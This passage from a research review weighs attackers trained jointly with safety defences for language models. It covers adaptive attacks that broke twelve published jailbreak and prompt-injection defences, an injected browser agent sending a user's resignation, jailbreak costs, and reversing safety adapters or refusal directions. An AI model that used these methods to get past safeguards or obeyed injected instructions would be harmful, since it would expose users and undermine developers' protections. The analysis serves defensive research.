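Joint training produces attackers of varying quality. With ten tries per request, AdvGame's attacker got unsafe answers to 56 percent of HarmBench requests from the original Qwen2.5-7B, and to 11 percent from its own defender. Against the original model, it beat two established attack methods and did somewhat worse than a third, which needs access to the model's internals. MAGIC's attacker ended up weaker against unfamiliar models than an untrained one. It had been stronger halfway through training, though, and a developer who saved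 that version would still have the stronger attacker.

Training against a weak attacker still gives a defender some protection. Paulus and colleagues tried an attacker that learned only to produce output in the right format, not to succeed. Attack success against the resulting defender was 5.1 percent on HarmBench and 16.6 percent on WildJailbreak, compared with 4.7 and 8.5 percent when the attacker also learned to succeed. The defender trained against the weaker attacker still improved greatly on the original model.

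When Wen and colleagues froze MAGIC's attacker after its supervised training, the defender was safer than with full co-training, with attack success on WildJailbreak at 12.7 percent instead of 19.8. But it answered only 81 percent of the safe XSTest questions instead of 94.5, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.2 to 23.5 percent. The attacker's continued learning in MAGIC therefore made the defender more useful but not safer, probably because the attacker is also rewarded for provoking wrong refusals and so keeps supplying the harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the defender most needs to train on.

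A defender trained on plain requests, with no attacker, was just as safe on WildJailbreak, again at 12.7 percent, but it refused half of the benchmark's harmless requests. A developer who doesn't want to create an attacker would need another source of difficult harmless examples.

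## Do defences hold against attackers trained on them?

Most published defences fail against an attacker that optimises against them with enough time and computing power. During co-training, the attacker and defender take turns, but a released defender stays the same until its next update, while attackers can keep optimising. A few defences have still done well against attackers trained on them, and some commercial models now take hours to break where earlier ones took minutes.

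### The advantage of moving second

Let s(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. A static test replays a stored attack a₀ and measures s(a₀, d). An adaptive attacker searches for whatever works best on this particular defence, and obtains

max over attacks a: s(a, d)

This is at least as high as s(a₀, d), because the attacker can still use the stored attack. In the following example, which uses invented success rates, a developer chooses between two defences and an attacker chooses between two attacks.

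| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 2% | 90% |
| Defence B | 60% | 10% |

In a static test with attack 1, defence A looks excellent and B looks poor. But if the attacker chooses after seeing the defence, attacks succeed 90 percent of the time against A and 60 percent against B, so B is the better choice. If the developer could choose after seeing the attack, they would use A against attack 1 and B against attack 2, and the success rate would be at most 10 percent instead of 60.

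A developer can regain some of this advantage by changing the defence after release, as Kaneko and colleagues do with a rewriter that keeps learning during use. Most defences in research papers never change after publication.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The others mainly address prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

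The researchers used four kinds of search, each of which proposes attacks, scores them and uses the scores to propose better ones. The gradient method uses the target's internals to calculate which changes to the wording would help. The reinforcement-learning method trains a language model with GRPO, as in a jailbreak generator. The third is a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the variations. For the fourth, the researchers held an online competition with more than 500 people. On each defence, they ran only the search they thought most likely to succeed.

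| Kind of defence | Defence | Automated search | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | Genetic | Above 95% |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | Genetic | Above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
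| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | Genetic | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Genetic | Above 90% for each |
| Filter | PIGuard | Genetic | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | Genetic | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, reported 2 percent on a benchmark's stored attacks. When Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on the stored attacks, success rates were also as low as 1 percent.

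Of the twelve defences, RPO is the closest to a safety rewriter. It optimises a defensive prompt against a collection of earlier attacks and some newly generated ones, then adds the finished prompt to the user's request. The gradient method also broke RPO, with a success rate of 96 percent. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without defences of this kind. The optimised prompt apparently blocked little beyond a particular set of attacks.

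None of the twelve defences is a trained model that rewords users' requests, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety rewriters. But Kaneko and colleagues ran their attacks with the rewriter in place, and the strongest attack still succeeded on about a third of requests. An attacker with far more computing power would probably do better.

The team checked all the attacks by hand, so judge errors, which inflate many reported success rates, do not explain these results. But the test conditions favoured the attacker. Some searches had access to the target's internals, and the search against the filters received each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service need not reveal. The researchers also assumed ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. In their view, a defence that a cluster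 of processors can overcome in a day does not provide the kind of security that cryptography does. That is a reasonable standard for a defence presented as robust, but it doesn't show how many real attackers would make the effort. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

The favourable conditions matter less given the results of the human competition, where participants had only limited information and feedback yet succeeded in every scenario. On a subset of scenarios where the genetic search also ran, it succeeded 69 percent of the time and the participants 100 percent. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, which is relevant to a company with a popular product because it also faces many attackers.

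Simple algorithms break image-recognition defences far more reliably than people can, because they can change the numbers that make up an image slightly and smoothly. Language models are harder to attack this way, since small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. In 2025, automated attacks on language models were therefore still a poor guide to the worst case, and a person may still break a defence after a learned attacker fails.

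### Attacks optimised during training

Nasr and colleagues also describe a more successful approach from image recognition. Researchers there first trained models on fixed collections of attacks, but these models failed when attackers adapted. Later, researchers searched for a new attack against the current model at every step of training. This made the models robust, but only against the kinds of attack that the search covered.

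Co-training is the nearest equivalent for language models, but the defender trains only on the attacks that its attacker finds. Image researchers can define the range of possible attacks exactly, for instance as all changes that keep every pixel within a small distance of its original value. Requests have no such range, because two requests for the same thing can have no wording in common. A defender may therefore learn to stop nearly everything its own attacker writes and still fail against other attackers, as the co-trained defender of Liu and colleagues did.

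Training a defence against an attacker helps only if that attacker resembles the ones that come later, as Data Sentinel, one of the twelve broken defences, illustrates. Its designers trained it with a min-max objective, in which the detector improves against attacks chosen to be as hard for it as possible. In their own tests, which included some adaptive attacks, it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack still redirected the target from its assigned task to a different one, which the target performed about as accurately as it would have with no defence.

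### Testing with a new attacker for each model

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell obtained better results for the defender in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026). Their method uses pairs of plain and disguised requests, like the supervised stage of Kaneko and colleagues' rewriter, but changes the target model instead of the prompt. It trains the model to have the same internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for the disguised request as for the plain one. If the model would refuse the plain request, it should then refuse the disguised one.

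The training minimises

L = Σ ‖ h(disguised) − h₀(plain) ‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of a frozen copy of the original. The sum runs over every layer and over the last few tokens (word fragments), usually about six, that both inputs share. These tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply, so the training acts just before the model begins to reason. Training each model required only about 100 harmful pairs and 100 ordinary prompts.

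The researchers compared this with an output-based method, which trains the model to answer the disguised request with the reasoning and reply that the original model gave to the plain one. They applied both methods to five reasoning models and trained a new attacker against each version of each model. They also adapted both methods to prompt injection and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of the attacker's attempts succeeded, out of 40 for each harmful request and eight for each injection.

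| Target model | Jailbreak: no defence | Jailbreak: activations | Jailbreak: outputs | Injection: no defence | Injection: activations | Injection: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 37 | 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 0 | 15 | 91 | 50 | 43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0 | 30 | 96 | 59 | 94 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 14 | 36 | 100 | 63 | 81 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 33 | 57 | 100 | 96 | 98 |

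With activation training, three of the five models resisted nearly all the jailbreaks of an attacker trained on them. This is among the best evidence that a fixed defence can hold against an adaptive attack. But the attackers were fairly weak. On Qwen3-1.7B with output-based training, the trained attacker broke only 36 percent of requests with 40 attempts at each, while stored jailbreaks succeeded 51 percent of the time, so the attacker had not found the worst case. Shah and colleagues also note that they did not test gradient-based attacks, and that neither method gives complete security.

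The injection results are much worse. After activation training on Gemma, the stored attacks in the matching benchmark succeeded 2 percent of the time, while the trained attacker succeeded 96 percent of the time. The 2 percent is an average over single attempts and the 96 percent counts the best of eight, but that doesn't explain the gap, because eight independent attempts at 2 percent each would succeed at least once only about 15 percent of the time.

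Results for GPT-OSS-20B show that a static test can favour the wrong defence. On the same benchmark, stored attacks succeeded 28 percent of the time after output-based training and 39 percent after activation training. The trained attacker succeeded 57 percent of the time after output-based training but 37 percent after activation training.

The method may work better on jailbreaks because the models already refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, so training only has to extend that refusal to disguised ones. A model facing an injection has to ignore an instruction that would be acceptable if it came from the user. The injected instruction in this test was harmless, so the model had no harmful content to react to.

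Two further experiments suggest where the protection against jailbreaks comes from. The researchers first replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that had ended in compliance. The activation-trained models still refused at least 98 percent of the time, whereas most of the output-trained ones complied. In the activation-trained models, the refusal therefore seems to be decided before the reasoning starts. The researchers also found that the training had shifted Qwen3-8B's activations in roughly a single direction. Adding that shift to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and removing it from the defended model made it comply with most of them. The defence therefore offers little protection against someone who has the weights and can alter the activations.

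Activation training also reduces general ability somewhat. In the jailbreak experiments, it lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with at most 2.4 points for output-based training.

### Misleading the attacker's judge

An attacker that learns from scores can be misled by inaccurate ones. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this against attacks that run over several turns of a conversation, in which a judge scores each answer for harmfulness and the attacker uses the score to decide what to write next. D-Judge rewords the target's answers before the attacker receives them. The new wording keeps the meaning but makes a fairly harmless answer look more harmful to a judge, so the scores indicate progress that the attack hasn't made.

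The researchers built their training data by having a language model reword answers to seem more or less harmful. They measured the effect with Llama Guard and discarded rewordings that changed the meaning. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these pairs, first to imitate the more harmful-looking version and then with direct preference optimisation, which Paulus and colleagues use for co-training. When the model is used, a separate check rejects any rewording that changes the original answer's meaning.

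With GPT-4o as the target, D-Judge cut the average success rate of five such attacks from 58.3 to 8.6 percent. The next best defence in the comparison, a filter, cut it to 40.4 percent. The researchers measured success on the target's original answers, so the rewording could not distort the result. The quality of ordinary answers fell from 8.99 to 8.34 on MT-Bench, although an automated judge also produces those scores. Performance hardly changed on a test of following instructions that doesn't rely on a judge's opinion.

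Some of D-Judge's protection comes from attacks stopping too soon. An attack ends when the judge gives an answer the highest score, even if the answer contains nothing useful. The strongest of the five attacks succeeded 73.0 percent of the time without D-Judge and 17.0 percent with it. When the attack continued past the highest score, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time against D-Judge. That figure is probably more realistic, because a person reading the answers would also continue.

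Better judges are harder to mislead. In a test of the same attack with a different scoring scale, D-Judge cut the attack's success rate from 51.6 to 6.4 percent when the attacker used GPT-4o as its judge, but only from 65.2 to 34.8 percent when the judge was the newer GPT-5.4. Warning the judge that the answers might have been reworded made almost no difference.

Gong and colleagues also trained the rewriter in the opposite direction, to make answers look less harmful. This version still held the strongest attack to 34.8 percent, and the attacker needed more steps. The defence apparently works by making the scores uninformative, and the same kind of data can train it in either direction.

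D-Judge's effect on a jailbreak generator trained by reinforcement learning is less clear, because the attacks in these tests revise their prompts but not their own parameters. With GRPO, adding the same amount to every score in a group does not change the training update. To disrupt the training, the rewording would have to change the order of the scores or push them all to the maximum, leaving no differences to learn from.

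The researchers acknowledge that D-Judge is also unlikely to stop an attacker that prepares prompts on a different model and then sends the finished versions. D-Judge makes it harder to search for working prompts on the protected model, but it doesn't make the model safer.

### OpenAI's private attacker

A company can repeat the cycle of attack and defence before outsiders see any of it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent reads pages and emails and can click and type for the user, so a successful injection could make it send private documents or move money.

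Before choosing its final attack, the attacker can test a draft in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a complete record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft and can repeat the process several times. OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to users, so outside attackers have less information. This could be a large disadvantage, since Kaneko and Baldwin found that attacks need far fewer queries when the attacker can see the target's reasoning.

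The attacker produced injections that led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. Some injections used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that had worked, giving priority to those it still failed to resist, and released the improved version to all Atlas users. The attacks also showed where monitoring and other safeguards needed work. When outsiders develop a new attack technique, the company can imitate it and put it through the same process.

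The company expects this to lower the risk because it can see inside its own models, knows its defences and has a lot of computing power. It may find a weakness before an outsider does, and each repair makes the next attack harder. But it compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and thinks no one is likely to ever fully solve it. Attackers will keep adapting, and they can hide instructions in almost anything the agent reads. An agent that has to interpret ordinary language from strangers can't rely on a fixed rule to separate harmless text from malicious instructions.

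The announcement gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it is hard to tell how much safer the agent became. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of known injections delivered through search results and other tools. The score for resisting them rose from 0.42 for GPT-5.1 to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these are stored attacks, so the improvement may overstate the protection against new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor on a jailbreak test in which the attacker adapts during the conversation. OpenAI calls that test's results directional and runs the test on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public product.

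Since August 2026 the system card has also covered tests with GPT-Red, the attacker that Wallace and colleagues describe. Separately, the company used more than 700,000 processor hours (about 80 years on one processor) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. Few outsiders could run a search that large, but they could still find a jailbreak it missed.

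### How long a jailbreak takes to find

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. AISI broke the first in about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same comparison as a 40-fold increase in expert effort.

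The increase applies to biological misuse, where companies have invested heavily. Davies says that a model that resists biological requests for about five hours may be broken in about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Times for the latest models also vary by company, from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models are only slightly harder to break, so Davies credits the improvement to deliberate work on safeguards, such as separate classifiers and special training. Models with public weights have improved much less, because an attacker can remove their safeguards directly.

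In 2026, testers were still finding some universal jailbreaks within hours. *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, published by The Decoder, reports that AISI took six hours in the spring to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request it tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites the system card. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

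These times do not show that defenders have stopped making progress, because they concern cybersecurity instead of biology and the testers have also improved. Davies says AISI has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does most of the searching, hours of expert time are a poor measure of how hard a model is to break.

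Defences can also be compared by the cost of breaking them. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. This is consistent with AISI's success against GPT-5.6, because AISI tested the model before its final repairs, and a model that withstands one test can still break under a longer or more skilful attack.

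OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model refuses fewer harmless requests. Both results come from the company's own tests, and a refusal rate doesn't show how long a determined attacker would need to jailbreak the model.

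### A rising price that is still affordable

Some attacker can nearly always get past a defence. Nasr and colleagues broke or seriously weakened every defence they tried, and AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Attacks now take more resources, but only for some models and some kinds of request. These findings are compatible because Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample resources, while AISI and FAR.AI measured the resources an attacker needed.

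Defences that take more effort to break keep out people with little skill or patience, and FAR.AI's results suggest that the effort required differs greatly between companies. An attacker who wants dangerous information, and doesn't care which model supplies it, will choose the easiest one to break. Someone who wants to hijack a particular company's browser agent can't switch to an easier target, so that company's own defences matter more.

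The time an attacker spends per answer also depends on how long a jailbreak keeps working. If a jailbreak takes seven hours of work to produce and works for 100 requests, each answer takes about four minutes. If the developer detects and blocks it after ten requests, each answer takes 42 minutes. Finding and repairing weaknesses quickly can therefore increase the work per answer, even when the developer can't prevent the first success. This doesn't help a published defence that nobody updates or a model whose weights are already public.

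## Do published defences make attacks cheaper?

Published defences contain parts that attackers can reuse, but most of these parts already have public substitutes, so reusing them probably saves attackers little. The saving is likely to be largest when researchers release a trained attack model or new pairs of plain and disguised requests. No study found so far measures the saving directly.

### What an attacker has to supply

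To build a jailbreak generator, an attacker needs a model to train, a judge to score the answers, a set of requests to train on, access to a target model, and the skill to make them work together. As an invented example, suppose these cost 10, 40, 30, 10 and 10 units, or 100 in total.

If a research group releases its judge, an attacker who would otherwise have had to build one saves 40 units. But if an equally good judge is already public, the attacker would never have paid those 40 units, and the release saves nothing. For each item,

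saving = cheapest way to get it before the release − cheapest way to get it after

Suppose a group releases a defence with its judge, training pairs and code. Small open models are free. A slightly worse judge is already public, and working around its faults takes 5 units of effort. No similar data are public, and reworking the released pairs for an attack takes 10 units.

| Item | Cost of building it | Cheapest option before | Cheapest option after | Saving |
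|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator model | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge | 40 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Data | 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Access to a target | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Skill | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 28 | 27 |

The judge and the data would cost 70 units to build, but releasing them saves the attacker only 25. The saving may be even smaller, because the attacker needs only an answer and may not have to train a generator to get it. If an already public jailbreak would get the same answer for 20 units, training a generator costs more than that both before and after the release, so the release saves nothing.

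Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies similar reasoning to whole models with downloadable weights. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to a comparable one. Commey expresses the chance that someone still lacks a substitute after t years as e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which that kind of person finds one. With the paper's illustrative rates, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, so if a model is withheld, they have only a 39 percent chance of still lacking one after a year. For opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route, the chance is close to 100 percent.

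If the same holds for attack components, the saving goes mainly to people with little money or skill. But those people can't do much with a classifier or training code. They benefit most from things they can use as they are, such as finished prompts or a trained attacker model.

Publishing a typical safety rewriter gives attackers few new resources. The small model that developers start from is already public, and the judge usually is too. Wang and colleagues, for example, used Gemma-2B and Llama Guard 2. Anyone who could run the training at all could easily change the reward in the code. Publication adds the training pairs, if they are new, and the finished rewriter, which an attacker can use to practise against that particular defence.

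### Safety classifiers

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker on the scores of Llama Guard 4, an open safety classifier, to avoid the cost of querying the target models. The classifier replaced the judge and, during training, the target as well. Training offline also avoids the account suspensions that commercial services impose for harmful queries. The trained attacker beat its untrained version in all six tests on models that generate text.

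However, an attacker has many such classifiers to choose from. Researchers have also released Llama Guard 2 and 3, Qwen3Guard and the classifier that comes with HarmBench, and anyone can pay to use a general model such as GPT-4.1 as a judge. Releasing one more classifier of about the same quality therefore doesn't make attacks cheaper.

A more accurate classifier would save an attacker some effort, because an attacker trained on a judge's mistakes wastes effort on false successes. The riskiest classifier to release is probably the one a company uses to protect its own product. An attacker with a copy could find out which prompts get through without the company ever seeing the failed attempts.

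### Trained attackers

A trained attacker is more useful to someone planning an attack than a classifier is, because it includes the generator, some of the skill, and the results of many queries to a target. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) increased the effectiveness of Jailbreak-R1, an attacker that another group had trained by reinforcement learning and released.

Their results also come closest to measuring how much effort attackers save. They gave several attackers, all running on the same 7-billion-parameter model, 120 attempts at each HarmBench request. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one attempt worked. ReNeLLM is an older public method that needs no specially trained attacker.

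| Target model | Untrained attacker | Jailbreak-R1 | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.0 | 64.5 | 77.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.5 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.0 | 75.5 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0 | 58.5 | 56.0 |
| Average | 38.1 | 61.4 | 68.3 |

Jailbreak-R1, the released attacker, raised the average by 23 points compared with an untrained model. It did worse than the older method, ReNeLLM, on three targets and only 2.5 points better on the fourth, so someone who already knew about ReNeLLM would have gained little from the release of Jailbreak-R1.

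Hu and colleagues also let the attackers keep learning while they attacked. The untrained model then reached an average of 57.3 percent within the same 120 attempts, not far below the released attacker without further learning. An attacker could therefore learn most of the released attacker's advantage during the attack, though this required more computing power and technical skill. The released attacker also improved with further learning, reaching 79.0 percent.

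Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their best attacker with SEMA, an attacker whose developers had supplied the trained weights. Against GPT-4.1, their attacker succeeded on 90 and 91 percent of requests on two benchmarks, and SEMA succeeded on 92.5 and 84.5 percent. Someone who already has SEMA gains little from a second attacker of about the same strength.

### Whether trained attackers work on other models

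A released attacker saves more if it also works on models it wasn't trained against. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-4.1, and it succeeded on 82 to 93 percent of requests to three models it hadn't seen in training: Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

Shah and colleagues, by contrast, report that the attackers they trained to test their defences did not seem to transfer easily to frontier models, though they give no figures. They released the attackers partly for this reason and partly because other papers had already published stronger attacks on frontier systems.

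The two findings are compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested transfer from a large commercial model to three small open ones, and their attacker could read each reply and adjust over several turns. Shah and colleagues tested the harder direction, from fairly small open models to the best-protected commercial ones. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) is consistent with both findings. It tested 20 open models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters, and found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it works strongly on the first model and if the two models are similar. It also describes transfer as inconsistent, especially to models with heavy safety training.

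Transfer therefore seems to work best on small open models, where attackers need it least, because these models are easy to break by other means and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals directly. Transfer could save attackers much more work on a well-protected commercial model, but the little evidence available suggests that trained attack models don't carry over easily to such targets.

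The cost of an attack also depends on how much is already public. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the full report on FAR.AI's tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of them because they expected companies to have blocked exact copies of well-known prompts. They counted a combination of techniques as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one area, such as biological weapons or cyber attacks. By picking combinations at random, without a trained attacker, they could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

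The same tests suggest that the ledger's 10 units for skill are too low. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Random search would therefore need to try about 12 times as many combinations as an expert on Grok and 26 times as many on Gemini, although the expert's time also costs money. The experts' advantage came mostly from better exploiting weaknesses that random search had already found. Readers of a paper that explains which attacks work can gain some of this skill even if no code is released.

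### Pairs of plain and disguised requests

Paired data that can train a rewriter can probably also train a jailbreak generator if the inputs and outputs are swapped. The pairs may also be the hardest part to replace. Shah and colleagues trained on only about 100 jailbreak pairs per model because it was hard to obtain more jailbreaks that worked on their target models.

Even so, they took some of their pairs from collections other researchers had already published. A defence that repackages public jailbreaks gives an attacker nothing new. New pairs are more useful to an attacker at first, but become less so as companies train on them or block them. The general idea behind a disguise stays useful longer than its exact wording, which is why Timm and colleagues rewrote the techniques they collected.

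Defenders also reuse this kind of material. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared their method with RESTA, an earlier defence that needs an unsafe copy of a model to work out what safety training added to the original. RESTA's developers had released a dataset for making a model unsafe. Without it, Han and Takahashi would have had to make their own before they could run the comparison.

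*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes judging published attacks by how much they improve a defence trained on them. In its experiments, an attack's success rate was only weakly related to its usefulness for defence, and the attacks that helped most individually did not always make the best training set together. If this holds more widely, the data that defenders need most may not be what would help an attacker most.

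### A safety adapter with a sign that can be reversed

Han and Takahashi's own defence is the clearest case of an artifact whose developers warn that it could be used for attacks. It is meant for companies that download an open model that someone else has fine-tuned, or trained further for a task such as coding. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it, and the company may be unable to repeat the original safety training.

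The adapter is a small set of changes to the model's weights. Han and Takahashi compute it once from the original, safety-trained model and can then add it to any fine-tuned version of that model without more training. In its main version, they feed harmful and harmless prompts to the original model, average its internal activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v, that separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones and is linked to refusal. The adapter strengthens whatever the affected parts of the model compute along v:

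new component along v = (1 + λ) × old component

The strength λ is 0.2 for the smaller models, so a component of 10 becomes 12. If the sign of the change were reversed, it would become 8, and the model would presumably refuse less often.

The table shows the average scores of fine-tuned models before and after adding the adapter. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Original model | Safety | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
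|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

In every family, both safety scores rose, mostly by modest amounts, and over-refusal got worse. The exact gains are uncertain because the three automated judges that voted on each answer all agreed on only 22 percent of answers. Relying on a single judge could turn a safety gain into a loss. The tests also used fixed prompts, with no attacker that adapted to the patched models.

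Han and Takahashi warn that someone could apply a leaked or stolen adapter with its sign inverted to reduce refusals. They did not measure how well this would work. One adapter serves every fine-tuned version of the same original model, so an inverted one might also work on all of them.

The warning is reasonable, but the adapter would save an attacker little effort. Computing the direction for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor, using about 6,000 prompts from public benchmarks. Anyone able to apply the adapter already has a model's weights and can usually download the original model too. Earlier research had shown how to remove refusals by editing weights along such a direction. Han and Takahashi report that this method produced harmful answers to as many as 80 percent of HarmBench requests on some Qwen models.

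Models with their refusals already removed are also free to download. Han and Takahashi tested one based on Llama 3.2 1B, and it scored only 1.9 points lower on safety than the original. The small gap may be due more to the model's very small size and noisy judges than to the technique, but it isn't evidence that reversing the direction is especially powerful.

Releasing one variant of the adapter would save an attacker more work. To build it, Han and Takahashi had the original model answer the prompts and the three judges label the answers, which they describe as the expensive step. However, the simpler method might serve the attacker just as well.

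An inverted adapter doesn't work against a commercial model whose weights are secret. At most, an attacker could use it to make an unrestricted model that writes the attacks, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that such models make poor attackers without further training.

The reversal that Shah and colleagues measured on their own defence mainly removed that defence. An attacker could have got much the same result by downloading the original Qwen3-8B, which is public.

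Directions unrelated to safety can also weaken refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined steering vectors, which developers add to a model's activations to control its behaviour. The vectors changed the success rate of jailbreaks by interfering with refusal, and the effect was larger in larger models. Removing the part that overlapped with refusal restored only some of the lost safety. Attackers could therefore still find directions that weaken a model's refusals even if developers kept their safety adapters private.

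### Safety-trained models released beside their originals

Companies that publish open models often release two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and a version with safety training. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone with both could combine them, without any training, to produce more harmful output than either gave alone. For Llama 2, automated classifiers rated 37 percent of the combination's answers harmful on average, compared with 21 percent for the base model and 2 percent for the safety-trained one, even though the researchers had instructed both to be malicious.

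Here the defence itself supplied what the attack needed, because the difference between the two models shows what the safety training rewarded, and the attack reverses that reward. Zhou and colleagues argue that the more effort developers put into safety training, the more harm an attacker can do by reversing it. They call for developers to reconsider open releases, even of models with safety training.

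An attacker gains only the difference between 21 and 37 percent, because the base model already rarely refuses. The finding is about models from 2023 and earlier, and a higher rate of harmful answers doesn't mean that the answers would help anyone do damage. The method produces harmful text from open models and does not break into a protected one, so it is weak evidence on whether jailbreaking commercial systems has become easier.

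### The drug-discovery model

The best-known case of a reversed safety reward comes from drug discovery rather than language models. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how researchers at the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals prepared a talk on possible misuses of AI in their field for an arms-control conference in Switzerland. Their software normally penalised toxicity in the molecules it proposed, but for the talk they made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including a known nerve agent, though nobody made any of them.

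Urbina and colleagues, who published the result, wrote that in decades of work on human health they had never thought about misuse. They reversed only one part of what the software optimised, and an attacker would have to change a rewriter's reward in the same way. The reversal was quick because the company already had a working generator, a model that predicted toxicity, the data and the expertise. The case shows that changing the sign takes little work for someone who has all of these, but not how much work a published system would save someone who doesn't.

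*A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a reply a few weeks later, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already has enough of them. The argument is that old poisons can substitute for new ones, so a list of new ones helps an attacker little, and the attacker must still make and deliver the poison. Jailbreaks differ in that a working prompt needs no manufacture. But the argument about substitutes still applies, since a new way to produce jailbreaks helps little against a model that old ones still break.

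### How to measure the saving

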